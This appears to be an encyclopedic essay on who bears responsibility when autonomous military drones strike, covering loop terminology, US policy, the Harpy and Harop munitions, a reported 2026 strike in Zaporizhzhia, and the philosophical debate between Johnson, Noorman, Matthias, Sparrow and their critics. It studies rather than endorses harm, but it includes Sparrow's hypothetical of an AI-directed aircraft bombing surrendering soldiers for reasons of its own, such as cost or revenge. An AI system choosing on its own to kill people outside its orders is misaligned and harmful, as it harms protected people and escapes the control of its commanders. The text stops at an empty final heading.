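# Human responsibility for autonomous military drones, and when a drone strike is an act of war

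## What an autonomous drone does and what people still decide

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Some military drones fit this definition, but with many others a person at a screen still picks every target. Because the definition depends on the person's role in choosing targets, a cheap drone with a hobbyist's computer on board can be autonomous while a far more expensive one is not.

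Even the most autonomous drone has people around it. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write on the ethics of computing, list what those people do. They decide when to launch the drone and what initial input to give it, they monitor it, and they decide whether to change its instructions or bring it home. The same short passage contains a claim about war: a drone's strike counts as an act of war because of the meaning that institutions such as governments attach to it. (An act of war is an act that a state treats, or may treat, as opening or continuing a war. The phrase belongs more to politics than to current international law.)

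That passage raises two questions. Do the decisions people make about a drone make them responsible for what it hits? And is a strike an act of war because of the damage it does, the intention behind it, or how governments and peoples interpret it?

### Remotely piloted drones, loitering munitions and autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, is an aircraft with no one aboard, whose weapons a person fires from a distance. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, the Reaper's basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons. They work from a ground control station over a satellite link and make much the same decisions about whom to attack as a crew in a cockpit would.

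A loitering munition is a one-way drone that searches an area and destroys itself on the target it finds. Israel Aerospace Industries makes one called Harop, and its brochure *HAROP* (2025) advertises that the drone can search a designated area with a camera for nine hours. According to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), the drone flies itself to that area while an operator checks its position and status from time to time over a two-way data link with a range of about 200 kilometres. The operator guides the attack and can call it off.

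Harpy, from the same company, is an autonomous weapon. It looks much like Harop from the outside, and the two share launch canisters, a ground control shelter and most of their training. Harop has a camera and an operator, but Harpy has a seeker that picks up radar emissions, and it dives on the radar it finds without anyone guiding the attack. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". Harpy is also a loitering munition. A drone can be both, because "loitering munition" refers to how it flies and how its flight ends, while "autonomous" refers to who picks the target.

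Johnson and Verdicchio call a machine autonomous when its course of action is established while it runs, without human intervention and based on the conditions around it. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs unaided, but it is not autonomous in this sense because its author settled every step in advance. Harpy is autonomous because where it dives depends on which radars transmit while it is in the air. Such drones select targets by matching what their sensors detect to a type of target. Harpy's seeker looks for radar signals, and a camera-guided drone compares its camera image with categories that its software has learned from thousands of images, such as "military truck". Which side owns the truck, or who is standing next to it, does not affect the selection unless the designers found a way to include that in the computation.

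### Human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop

Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners often classify weapons by a person's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A weapon has a human in the loop if it cannot attack until a person acts, as with Reaper and Harop. It has a human on the loop if it attacks by itself while a person watches and can step in. It has a human out of the loop if no person takes part between activation and attack, as with Harpy.

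People do not use these terms consistently. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and it uses "on the loop" for weapons that attack by themselves under human supervision. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, applies "on the loop" to a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot but fires only at a target that a person has picked. In the American usage, the person who picked the target is in the loop.

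The US Department of Defense mostly avoids the metaphor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, and that the policy did not require one. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what the operator has selected:

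- A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group. A model of tank is not.
- An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after activation with no further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

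Under these definitions, an autonomous weapon is still autonomous when a soldier supervises it on a screen and can abort its attack. *Warfare* similarly classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given place as "out of the loop", because the gun selects and attacks targets while it is on, even though a commander can switch it off. The entry treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree.

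The definitions may soon change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The same think tank argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone that delivers the explosive.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how awkward the categories can be to apply. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Russian operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that its software picked the exact target once it was close. The target was most likely propane tanks, which the software had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall instead and killed three civilians. This account relies largely on Ukrainian officers,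 drone experts and forensic investigators, who belong to one side of the war. But reporters photographed the small Nvidia computers inside two drones of the same kind, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

Sources disagree about whether that drone was autonomous. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (Hindustan Times, 2026) treats it as autonomous because the operators designated no target and left the drone to find something in a category it could recognise. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) counts it as less than fully autonomous because people chose the petrol station. The American definitions could support either reading. Propane tanks in general are a class of target, which points to an autonomous weapon, but the tanks at one named petrol station look rather like a specific group, which points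 the other way. Under either reading, people chose the petrol station before the software chose what to hit there, so if attacking a petrol station was wrong, part of the wrong lay in their choice.

### Launch, inputs, monitoring and recall

People make four decisions around an autonomous drone's flight, and these decisions differ a good deal in how they can affect an engagement, meaning a single attack on a single target.

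The **launch decision** is a person's decision to send the weapon out at a given time and place. It determines the region where the weapon will fly and rules out every target beyond the drone's range and endurance, but it can leave almost everything else open. IAI promotes Harpy as a weapon that forces can launch without prior intelligence on the target's location. The International Committee of the Red Cross treats this openness as part of what makes a weapon autonomous. In its account, as reported by the Hindustan Times, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

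**Inputs** are what people give the weapon before or during flight: a search area, a time limit, a description of the target, and rules for firing. They limit what the drone may hit. A search area can exclude a town, and a time limit can keep the drone from searching a road after the evening traffic starts. The Department of Defense requires its weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and an area that fit the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or return to the operator for more input. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read some of the inputs afterwards because the drone's computer was unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack.

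The inputs do not determine which of the objects within the limits the drone attacks, though, and they cannot guarantee that an object fitting the description is what the person had in mind. If the drone identifies a "rocket launcher" as a long vehicle with tubes on its back, a lorry carrying pipes may fit. Attacking the lorry would be what the American directive calls an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

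**Monitoring** means that a person watches the weapon while it operates. That person may learn only the drone's position and status, or may see what its camera sees, but this affects a later engagement only if they act on it. Monitoring also requires a communications link. Harop has one, but the Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas for reaching an operator and transmitted no radio signals, so no one could monitor them once they had left. Armies have a reason to accept this, because the enemy cannot jam a link that does not exist and the drone does not give away its operator's location.

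**Recall** means ordering the weapon to return, abort its attack or make itself harmless. It can prevent an engagement, but it cannot send the drone to a better target, which would take new inputs. According to IAI, Harop's operator can abort an attack in real time. Recalling a drone in flight requires a working link and enough time, and there may be very little time in Ukraine, where software often takes over for the last seconds of an attack. People can also, in effect, order a recall before take-off, for example by programming the drone to ditch in a field after half an hour. Johnson and Verdicchio acknowledge this, but reply that a person still has to decide whether, when and in what conditions to launch.

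Knowledge tends to increase and control to decrease over these four decisions. The officer at launch can prevent every possible harm by keeping the drone on the ground, but knows least about what it will meet. Someone watching a live picture just before impact may know exactly what the drone is about to hit, but has at most one option left. Much of the disagreement about responsibility arises because some people have the officer in mind and others the person watching.

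### Cause, blame, liability and account

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about drones often switch between them. It can mean that a person caused a harm. It can mean that a person is to blame for the harm, which normally requires some fault, such as malice, recklessness or a lack of due care. It can mean that a person or an organisation is legally liable, so that the law imposes a penalty or a duty to pay. It can also mean that someone must account for the harm by explaining what happened and answering questions about it.

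Suppose a delivery van's brakes fail and the van kills a cyclist. The driver, who was driving carefully, helped to cause the death but is not to blame. The mechanic who signed off the brakes without looking at them is to blame. In many legal systems the cyclist's family can sue the mechanic's employer, which has to pay for the mechanic's negligence even if its directors did nothing wrong. An inquiry then calls the fleet manager, who has to explain how the company checks its vans and may give an explanation that satisfies everybody.

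A person who launches a drone is one of the causes of the harm it does, but whether they are to blame also depends on things such as what they knew, what they could have found out, and how much care they took. The Department of Defense sets a standard of this kind when it tells those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war. Even if no individual is to blame, someone may still be liable or owe the victims an explanation.

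### The lorry across the border

In a hypothetical case, two countries are at war, and a neutral third country borders the fighting. An officer on one side launches a one-way drone to spend 30 minutes searching 20 square kilometres for rocket launchers. A soldier watches the flight on a screen and can order the drone to abort as long as the link holds. The drone hits a civilian lorry just inside the neutral country because the lorry fits its description of a rocket launcher.

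The drone is a loitering munition and an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. The officer decided to launch it and approved the area, the half-hour window and the target description it was given. The soldier was responsible for monitoring and recalling it. Neither of them chose the lorry or wanted to hit it.

The story leaves open why this happened. The officer may have drawn the search area carelessly, so that part of it lay across the border. The map may have been right but the navigation wrong, perhaps because the enemy was jamming satellite signals. The soldier may have seen the lorry clearly and frozen, or may have had only a blurred picture and two seconds to react. The outcome is the same in each case, and the same people helped cause it, but the blame is shared differently, and in some cases it is hard to say who, if anyone, is to blame.

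Who is responsible for the strike on the lorry: the officer, the soldier, the people who designed the drone, the state that sent it, or no one? Has the neutral country suffered an act of war even though nobody meant to attack it?

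## First view: people are always part of the weapon system

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the people who release a machine that can harm others are responsible for the consequences, and the machine is not. They think the public hears "autonomous" and imagines a machine with free will and interests of its own, which no programming could control. Engineers mean something much more modest by the word, and Johnson and Verdicchio start from that meaning.

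### Why autonomous machines are hard to predict

Suppose a program buys shares in the best company on the market, using its designers' exact definition of "best". If two companies tie, the designers can let the owner choose or have the program break the tie, perhaps alphabetically or at random. Johnson and Verdicchio consider the program more autonomous if it breaks ties itself, because it can then run without anyone's input. Sensors add to autonomy in the same way. A garden sprinkler that measures soil moisture doesn't need its owner to switch it off after heavy rain, as one on a timer does.

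Much of the unpredictability of autonomous machines comes from their users' lack of information. The owner of the moisture-sensing sprinkler, for example, will probably stop checking the garden. Someone who knew the program and everything the sensors detected could often predict what the machine would do next, but users rarely know all this. (Even with that information, no one could predict a program that takes its random numbers from the path of single photons.) Drone users mostly lack knowledge of the place the drone is flying over. An officer who launches Harpy, the drone that dives on radars, does not know which radars will be transmitting.

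Designers still set limits. They choose the moving parts, write the instructions that control them, and choose the sensors, which determine what the machine can react to. The direction a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, will turn next is unpredictable, but it clearly will not climb the wall. Johnson and Verdicchio think this holds even for machines that learn. Microsoft once took a chatbot offline because it had learned racial slurs from Twitter users, but it had learned only new things to tweet, not how to do other tasks such as online banking. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, makes a similar argument about military systems, by analogy with the idea that human rationality is always bounded.

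These limits are less reassuring for drones than for vacuum cleaners. The chatbot did harm while staying within its limits, because its tweets were themselves harmful. Likewise, a drone equipped to dive on a military lorry can also dive on a civilian one. Its designers can predict the kind of thing it will do but not which lorry it will hit.

### The people a machine depends on

Johnson and Verdicchio call the machine a "computational artefact". They use "AI system" to mean the machine together with the people who work with it, the arrangements they work in and the meaning it has for them. Researchers who study technology and society call this a sociotechnical system. Meaning is part of the system because some machines do nothing useful without it. A program for a new currency could run perfectly, but it becomes money only when people accept its records as having value.

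Johnson had already used her own refrigerator to make this point in *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (2014), a chapter she wrote with Merel Noorman, who studies responsibility and computing. In their example, the refrigerator regulates its own temperature, but only if Johnson pays the electricity bill and the staff of Dominion Virginia Power come to work. Calling the box in the kitchen "the refrigerator" is convenient, but it makes those people easy to forget.

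Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people involved in an AI system and the decisions they had to take to make it what it is. They accuse the philosopher Andreas Matthias of it. Matthias had argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. In his example, a robot dog called Aibo learns by trial and error that galloping saves its battery, gallops around a flat and injures a small child. Matthias calls this unforeseeable. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers gave the robot the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

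That reply works well for the robot dog, because a robot moving around a flat could obviously run into a child. It is weaker when careful designers could have missed the hazard, because the fact that people made the relevant decisions does not show that they could have made better ones with what they knew.

Military drones are often called "unmanned", which makes it easy to overlook the people involved. Elish (2018), in *(Dis)Placed Workers*, studied US Air Force drone operations and found that they depend on a great deal of human work that outsiders do not see. Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, also describes operators as central to the work but hard to see. Crews have rarely made this work visible themselves. Almost two decades after the Predator drone's first armed mission, *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* counted only three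 book-length personal accounts of flying one.

### The argument about drones

*Reframing AI Discourse* applies this to autonomous drones. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that such a drone flies as part of a military operation in which people make the decisions about launch, inputs, monitoring and recall. In their view, these people do much more than supply some input, so they are not just part of the drone's environment, like the weather.

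The argument depends heavily on the further point that someone still has to decide to launch the drone, even if engineers program the rest. Nobody could monitor or recall the Zaporizhzhia drones in flight, so for drones like those the argument has to rely on the launch and on the inputs people gave beforehand.

An army could automate the launch too, for instance by having a battery of drones take off whenever a sensor detects incoming fire. Johnson and Verdicchio do not discuss this case, but they hold that even when machines design a robot, one can always trace its goals back to a human designer's choice. They could similarly trace the launch back to whoever installed the battery and switched it on. This defense makes the claim that people are always involved almost certainly true, but also less informative, because the further back one has to go to find a person, the less that person knew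 about the strike.

The stronger claim is that releasing a machine that can hurt people is a human act, and that those who do it will be responsible for the consequences. The first part is hard to deny, but the second needs a reason that connects the act to the blame, because people also release cars and dogs into the world and are not to blame for every injury that follows.

### Delegating a task without delegating responsibility

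Johnson and Noorman supply part of the connection in their 2014 chapter. They distinguish three things people can mean when they call a machine an agent:

- **Causal efficacy.** The machine makes a difference to what happens, though only in combination with people.
- **Acting for someone.** The machine carries out a task on a person's behalf, as a literary agent does for a writer.
- **Autonomy.** In the moral sense, an agent thinks, chooses and acts for reasons. Engineers use the same word for a machine that operates without immediate human control.

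A drone is an agent in the sense that it causes things to happen. It can also act for someone, as can a landmine, to which people have delegated the task of killing or maiming whoever steps on it. But Johnson and Noorman think that calling these machines agents is a metaphor that does not extend to responsibility. A writer who hires a literary agent delegates some responsibility along with the task. The agent uses her own judgement, can come back to renegotiate, and can explain afterwards why she accepted a bad contract. A machine receives only the task, so if a clock runs backwards, its owner thinks it is broken and blames its makers.

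Responsibility therefore stays with people when they hand a task to a drone. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) takes the same position on military AI. It opens with a line from Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony to Congress, that a person can delegate responsibility and still have it.

The chapter also sets a condition that creates a problem for its own argument. Johnson and Noorman write that when people delegate tasks to machines, they can let the machine's behaviour vary only where they are indifferent to the variation, as with a clock that is a few milliseconds out. But people care which vehicle a drone hits, and an army buys an autonomous drone so that it will hit different things depending on what it finds. Either the army should not delegate this task, or there is another kind of delegation, in which people want the machine's behaviour to vary and care how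 it does.

### Tollon's objections to "autonomous agency"

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, Tollon accepts the causal and acting-for senses of agency but thinks both meanings of "autonomy" cause trouble.

Tollon argues that, in practice, developers alternate between preparing a system and running it, whereas the engineers' meaning of autonomy assumes that people finish preparing the system before it runs by itself. The system runs, hits an error, goes back to its developers for a fix and runs again, so any intelligence it has is the joint work of people and machine. If autonomy means independence from human control, it does not describe how anyone designs these systems.

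Johnson and Noorman can accept most of this, since it is close to what they mean by a sociotechnical system. They can also reply that the definition in *Reframing AI Discourse* applies to a machine while it is running. Engineers may revise Harpy's software for years, but once a Harpy is in the air, nobody helps it choose which radar to attack, and it does not return for repairs.

Tollon's objection to the moral meaning is more serious. Johnson bases human responsibility on a freedom that she describes as mysterious and outside ordinary causation. Tollon points out that this commits her to libertarianism about free will, the view that people choose freely and could not if earlier causes settled every choice. Many philosophers reject that view, and it would be odd to have to settle the debate before deciding who is responsible for a drone strike.

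But the argument probably doesn't need a theory of free will. Johnson and Noorman also give a practical reason for holding people responsible, which is that people behave differently when they expect to have to account for what they do. An officer who knows there will be an inquiry may check the map again, whether or not free will exists.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should make autonomous military robots responsive to human criticism and blame, and that they will eventually be able to. If blaming a robot changed how it later behaved, the argument from changed behaviour would apply to robots too, and Johnson and Noorman would need another reason to hold only people responsible.

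Tollon also uses a drone to argue that a machine can be autonomous without being responsible. In the example, a person programs the drone to strike a particular location. It flies there and carries out the strike unaided, but the people there turn out to be civilians. The error is human, and nobody would hold the drone responsible. Johnson and Noorman would surely agree, but the case is easy because a person chose the location and the drone had little left to select.

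### Who answers is a matter of negotiation

If responsibility always stays with people, we still have to say which people, because many are involved with a drone. Johnson and Noorman think the technology does not settle this. Their *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017) discusses "responsibility practices", the established ways in which a community understands, evaluates and distributes responsibility. Some are formal. Military codes require soldiers to follow a superior's orders, and courts have refined what that means. Others are informal, as when an engineer learns from colleagues what they expect and what they will not forgive.

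New machines unsettle these practices. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2014), Noorman argues that who is responsible for a military robot depends on continuing negotiations among the people involved about what the robot should do and what responsibility means. Noorman's case is the introduction of unmanned aircraft in the US armed forces. According to the Technology and Society article, engineers had been developing these aircraft for more than fifty years, but the debate about responsibility gathered pace only once armed forces were using them in operations. Pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and the services had to rethink whom to hold responsible for what. When it was published, the article described the United States as still developing the norms, policies and laws it needed.

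They also warn that the word "autonomous" can distort these negotiations. People called the newest unmanned aircraft autonomous because they could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by themselves, which is very different from choosing targets in combat. An aircraft that flies itself between waypoints in normal conditions may still need an operator to watch it in abnormal ones, and that operator has to know its status at all times. If a service takes the label too literally and gives the operator a poor display or several other jobs, the operator is still responsible for the aircraft but lacks the means to act responsibly.

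Such arrangements can become confusing even when a person fires the weapon. On 6 April 2011, a Predator pilot carried out an airstrike in Afghanistan's Sangin river valley that hit friendly forces. *Modern Military Operations* argues that communications technology had connected military groups with their own norms, and that such connections can suddenly leave it unclear who is responsible for a course of action.

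The Technology and Society article accepts that responsibility could become so unclear that no one can fairly be held responsible, but denies that complex technology would make this inevitable. It would happen because people had decided to trust a machine whose behaviour they could not fully predict, and to do without practices that make someone answer for it. In Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*, Johnson is fairly optimistic that they will not decide this, because experience with liability, insurance and public criticism suggests people will go on taking responsibility for their machines, including autonomous weapons. But these pressures are likely to be weaker in war than in civilian life, because the victims of a strike are often foreigners, who may have no court to go to and no vote in the country that launched the drone.

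### Being involved and being to blame

According to Noorman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts set three conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had some control over the outcome, been able to know that their action might lead to it, and acted freely. Someone can be deeply involved in a drone strike without meeting any of these conditions.

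Involving more people can also make blame harder to place. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Johnson and Noorman themselves warn that if the whole sociotechnical system is treated as the moral agent, responsibility may end up "everywhere and nowhere".

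Looking at the whole system can still reveal failures that an inspection of the machine would miss. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that two nearby warships had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. Inspecting Aegis would not reveal this mistake, since it lay in what the captains believed about the system. But finding the mistake does not tell us how much blame they deserve for deferring to a better-equipped ship.

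The appeal to practices faces a different problem, because a well-established practice can be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an accident although they had little or no control over the system. The media and the public tend to blame the nearest operator and overlook the technology and the managers higher up. The word "negotiation" may also suggest more equality than there is. A soldier at a screen has much less influence over the outcome than a general or a manufacturer, and the people under the drone usually have none.

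A practice might even assign responsibility to someone who had no part in the harm. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does, in exchange for the prestige of the office. Someone would then be answerable to the victims. But it would be strange to say that the office-holder had wronged them, unless accepting the post or allowing the robot's use was itself wrong.

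Johnson and Noorman do not defend every existing practice. The Technology and Society article recommends that designers and officials assign responsibilities early, while they can still change the machine, and make it possible for people to carry them out. For example, designers can build in recorders that let investigators reconstruct what happened, or choose a display that helps the operator act well. Brey, writing in the same volume as Johnson and Noorman, sensibly suggests first tracing how each person and object contributed to the harm, and then assigning responsibility only to the people. These proposals give grounds for calling some practices bad, such as blaming operators for strikes they could not have stopped. But those grounds are facts about what the operators knew and could control, not the fact that they were involved.

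### Who would have to answer for the lorry

On this view, the drone in the lorry case is not responsible. Which people are responsible depends on the facts, so an inquiry would need to hear from the officer, the soldier, the people who trained the software to recognise rocket launchers, those who tested it, the officials who bought it and whoever decided that one soldier could supervise it.

If the officer drew the search area carelessly across the border, the officer is to blame, much as if the weapon had been artillery. If enemy jamming pushed the drone off course, the inquiry should ask whether the designers and buyers had prepared for jamming, which is common in war, and whether anyone told the officer to keep a wide margin from the border. If the lorry was carrying pipes that looked like launch tubes, Johnson and Verdicchio's reply about the robot dog applies. Lorries often carry pipes,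 and the people who trained and tested the software should have thought of that.

The soldier is the person most likely to be blamed unfairly. Suppose a soldier monitoring a drone did not press the abort button, but the picture was blurred and there were only two seconds to react. A superior could easily write that up as the soldier's failure to supervise the drone. Looking at the whole system helps because it traces responsibility back to whoever designed the display and whoever gave the soldier an impossible task.

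Responsibility is harder to assign if everyone took reasonable care. An unlikely combination of faults could still kill the driver even if the designers had tested the software on thousands of civilian lorries, the officer had kept the area well clear of the border, and the soldier was alert. Johnson and Noorman would point to the people who decided to use a weapon that they knew would sometimes hit the wrong vehicle. Those people could have named someone in advance to answer for its mistakes, and the driver's family could then question that person and perhaps claim compensation from them. Being answerable in this way would not mean that this person, or anyone else, had done something wrong.

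## Second view: no one can fairly be blamed for what the machine chose

On the second view, if no one is to blame for the strike on the lorry, that is a serious problem with the drone. If a soldier had picked out the lorry and fired at it, people would ask whether the soldier was to blame. When software picks it out, there may be no one in the soldier's position. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which blame seems due although no one fairly deserves it.

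### How makers and users lose control of learning machines

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, whose example of a galloping robot dog Johnson and Verdicchio criticise. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that people are responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between different actions in light of them. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode and the user could not have controlled it.

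Sometimes nobody is responsible even for an accident with an ordinary machine. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, no one is to blame and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns by storing pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was. It drives into a hole because the ground there resembled ground that had been easy to cross. The technician gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly coded, and that the vehicle was acting partly on pictures it had collected on Mars.

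Matthias thinks programmers have lost control gradually, as their techniques changed. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only test it on examples. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, even testing has limits, because the system may keep changing while people use it. A lift that learns the traffic in an office tower has to try things out, and its makers can't rule out mistakes, such as leaving an executive stranded on the 34th floor, without stopping it from learning.

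The makers could find out how often the lift goes wrong, but Matthias argues in a footnote that this figure is no use in deciding who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that guarantees nothing about a particular lift. Many of the later replies to Matthias depend on the claim that such figures do help decide who is responsible.

How much of the argument applies to a drone depends on when the drone learns. If engineers freeze the software before take-off, they can test the same version that will fly, though they still can't read its weights as rules. Miller (2025), a philosopher who thinks some autonomous weapons may be acceptable under tight restrictions, suggests that a weapon is probably less unpredictable if it cannot learn during a mission.

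### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar idea to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error. The machine has its reasons, perhaps the cost of guarding prisoners or revenge for the loss of other robots, but none that would justify the attack. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. The argument runs roughly as follows:

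1. People can fight a war justly only if it is possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It is not fair to hold the programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon chose to do.
3. It is not fair to hold the commander who sent the weapon responsible for it either.
4. Nobody can hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. There is no one else to hold responsible.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

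Sparrow defends the requirement about just war by arguing that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the deaths and why they happened. Sparrow also argues that courts could not prosecute war crimes if no one were responsible for them, and that armies would then fight much worse wars. Sparrow accepts that there may be no culprit in an accident, but thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible, and that this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

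The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army accepted that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may do things the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This assumes that programmers can be blamed for a particular choice only if they could predict and control it, so knowing about the general danger is not enough.

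Sparrow concedes that commanders might be responsible for what autonomous weapons do if the weapons were merely unpredictable. Officers who fire long-range artillery accept that shells may land off target, and they are responsible when that happens. But autonomous weapons, unlike artillery, choose their own targets, and Sparrow thinks a commander's orders influence that choice without determining it. His argument assumes that foreseeing a risk does not make the commander responsible when the weapon's choice comes between the order and the death.

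Sparrow thinks we can hold the machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine something if it were innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to be destroyed would be as bad as sending a soldier to die, so the army would lose its main reason for building it.

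Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do. An army could declare the commander responsible for everything the weapon does. Someone would then answer for the deaths, but the army might punish a commander for something the commander could not control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the commander.

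The argument applies to fewer weapons than the title suggests. Sparrow says that "fire and forget" weapons with a limited ability to pursue a target raise no new ethical questions, and he is mainly worried about machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* calls this "strong" autonomy, the capacity to act for internal reasons and in light of one's own experience, and contrasts it with what roboticists usually mean by autonomy. Harpy and the Zaporizhzhia drones match signals or images to a category, and nothing reported about them suggests that they are autonomous in the strong sense. For drones like these, the case for a responsibility gap has to rest on Matthias's point that nobody could know which object the software would pick.

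The argument also applies to some attacks that a person approves. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires at an icon because software has labelled it hostile. If the label was wrong, we still have to ask who is responsible for it.

### Commanders who take a known risk

Many critics reject the claim about the commander. Miller argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results if they deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. In one of Miller's examples, which is close to the lorry case, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one and destroys it, with no chance for a human controller to intervene. Porter, in a thesis on responsibility for autonomous systems, traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate the task, even though they later lost control of it. In Porter's view, they are also to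 blame if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

Wood (2026) extends this to weapons that no one can contact after launch, and argues that such weapons execute processes rather than "decide" anything. If soldiers set limits on where and against what a weapon operates, the weapon can be an extension of their will. Wood compares such a weapon to a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick jumper to the office, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, so the owner, who does, should have considered the colleague's needs when setting it that morning.

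Even if a weapon did make its own choices, the commander might still be responsible. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against his conclusion. Adults who arm children and lead them into battle are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. Similarly, it is negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and let them drive off alone, even if they can nearly drive.

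These replies work well when the commander was reckless or careless. The thermostat's owner forgot about the colleague, and the adults who arm children know what is likely to happen. They apply less clearly to an officer who forgot nothing and had good reason to launch.

Suppose two officers launch identical drones on the same morning, after the same checks, over areas that look equally empty. The first officer's drone destroys a rocket launcher, and the second's hits a lorry and kills the driver. If the checks were slapdash, both officers are to blame for taking a risk they had no right to take. Philosophers disagree about whether the second officer is also to blame for the driver's death, since neither officer controlled which vehicles would turn up. Those who think luck can't affect blame will say the two officers deserve the same blame. Others will point out that we blame a drunk driver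 who kills someone more than one who gets home safely.

Now suppose the checks were thorough and the mission was important enough to justify the small remaining risk. Then neither officer is to blame for taking that risk. The second officer helped to cause the driver's death, knew that something like it could happen, and owes the family an explanation. But the explanation would be that the risk was justified, which still leaves the family with no one to blame.

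This suggests that Matthias was only partly right about statistics. We can't tell from a drone's error rate who is to blame for a particular death, but we need the error rate to judge the decision to launch. Someone can always be held responsible for that decision. For some deaths, though, there is still no one to blame, and whether this counts against the weapon depends on whether Sparrow is right about what a just war requires.

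### Deaths with no one to blame

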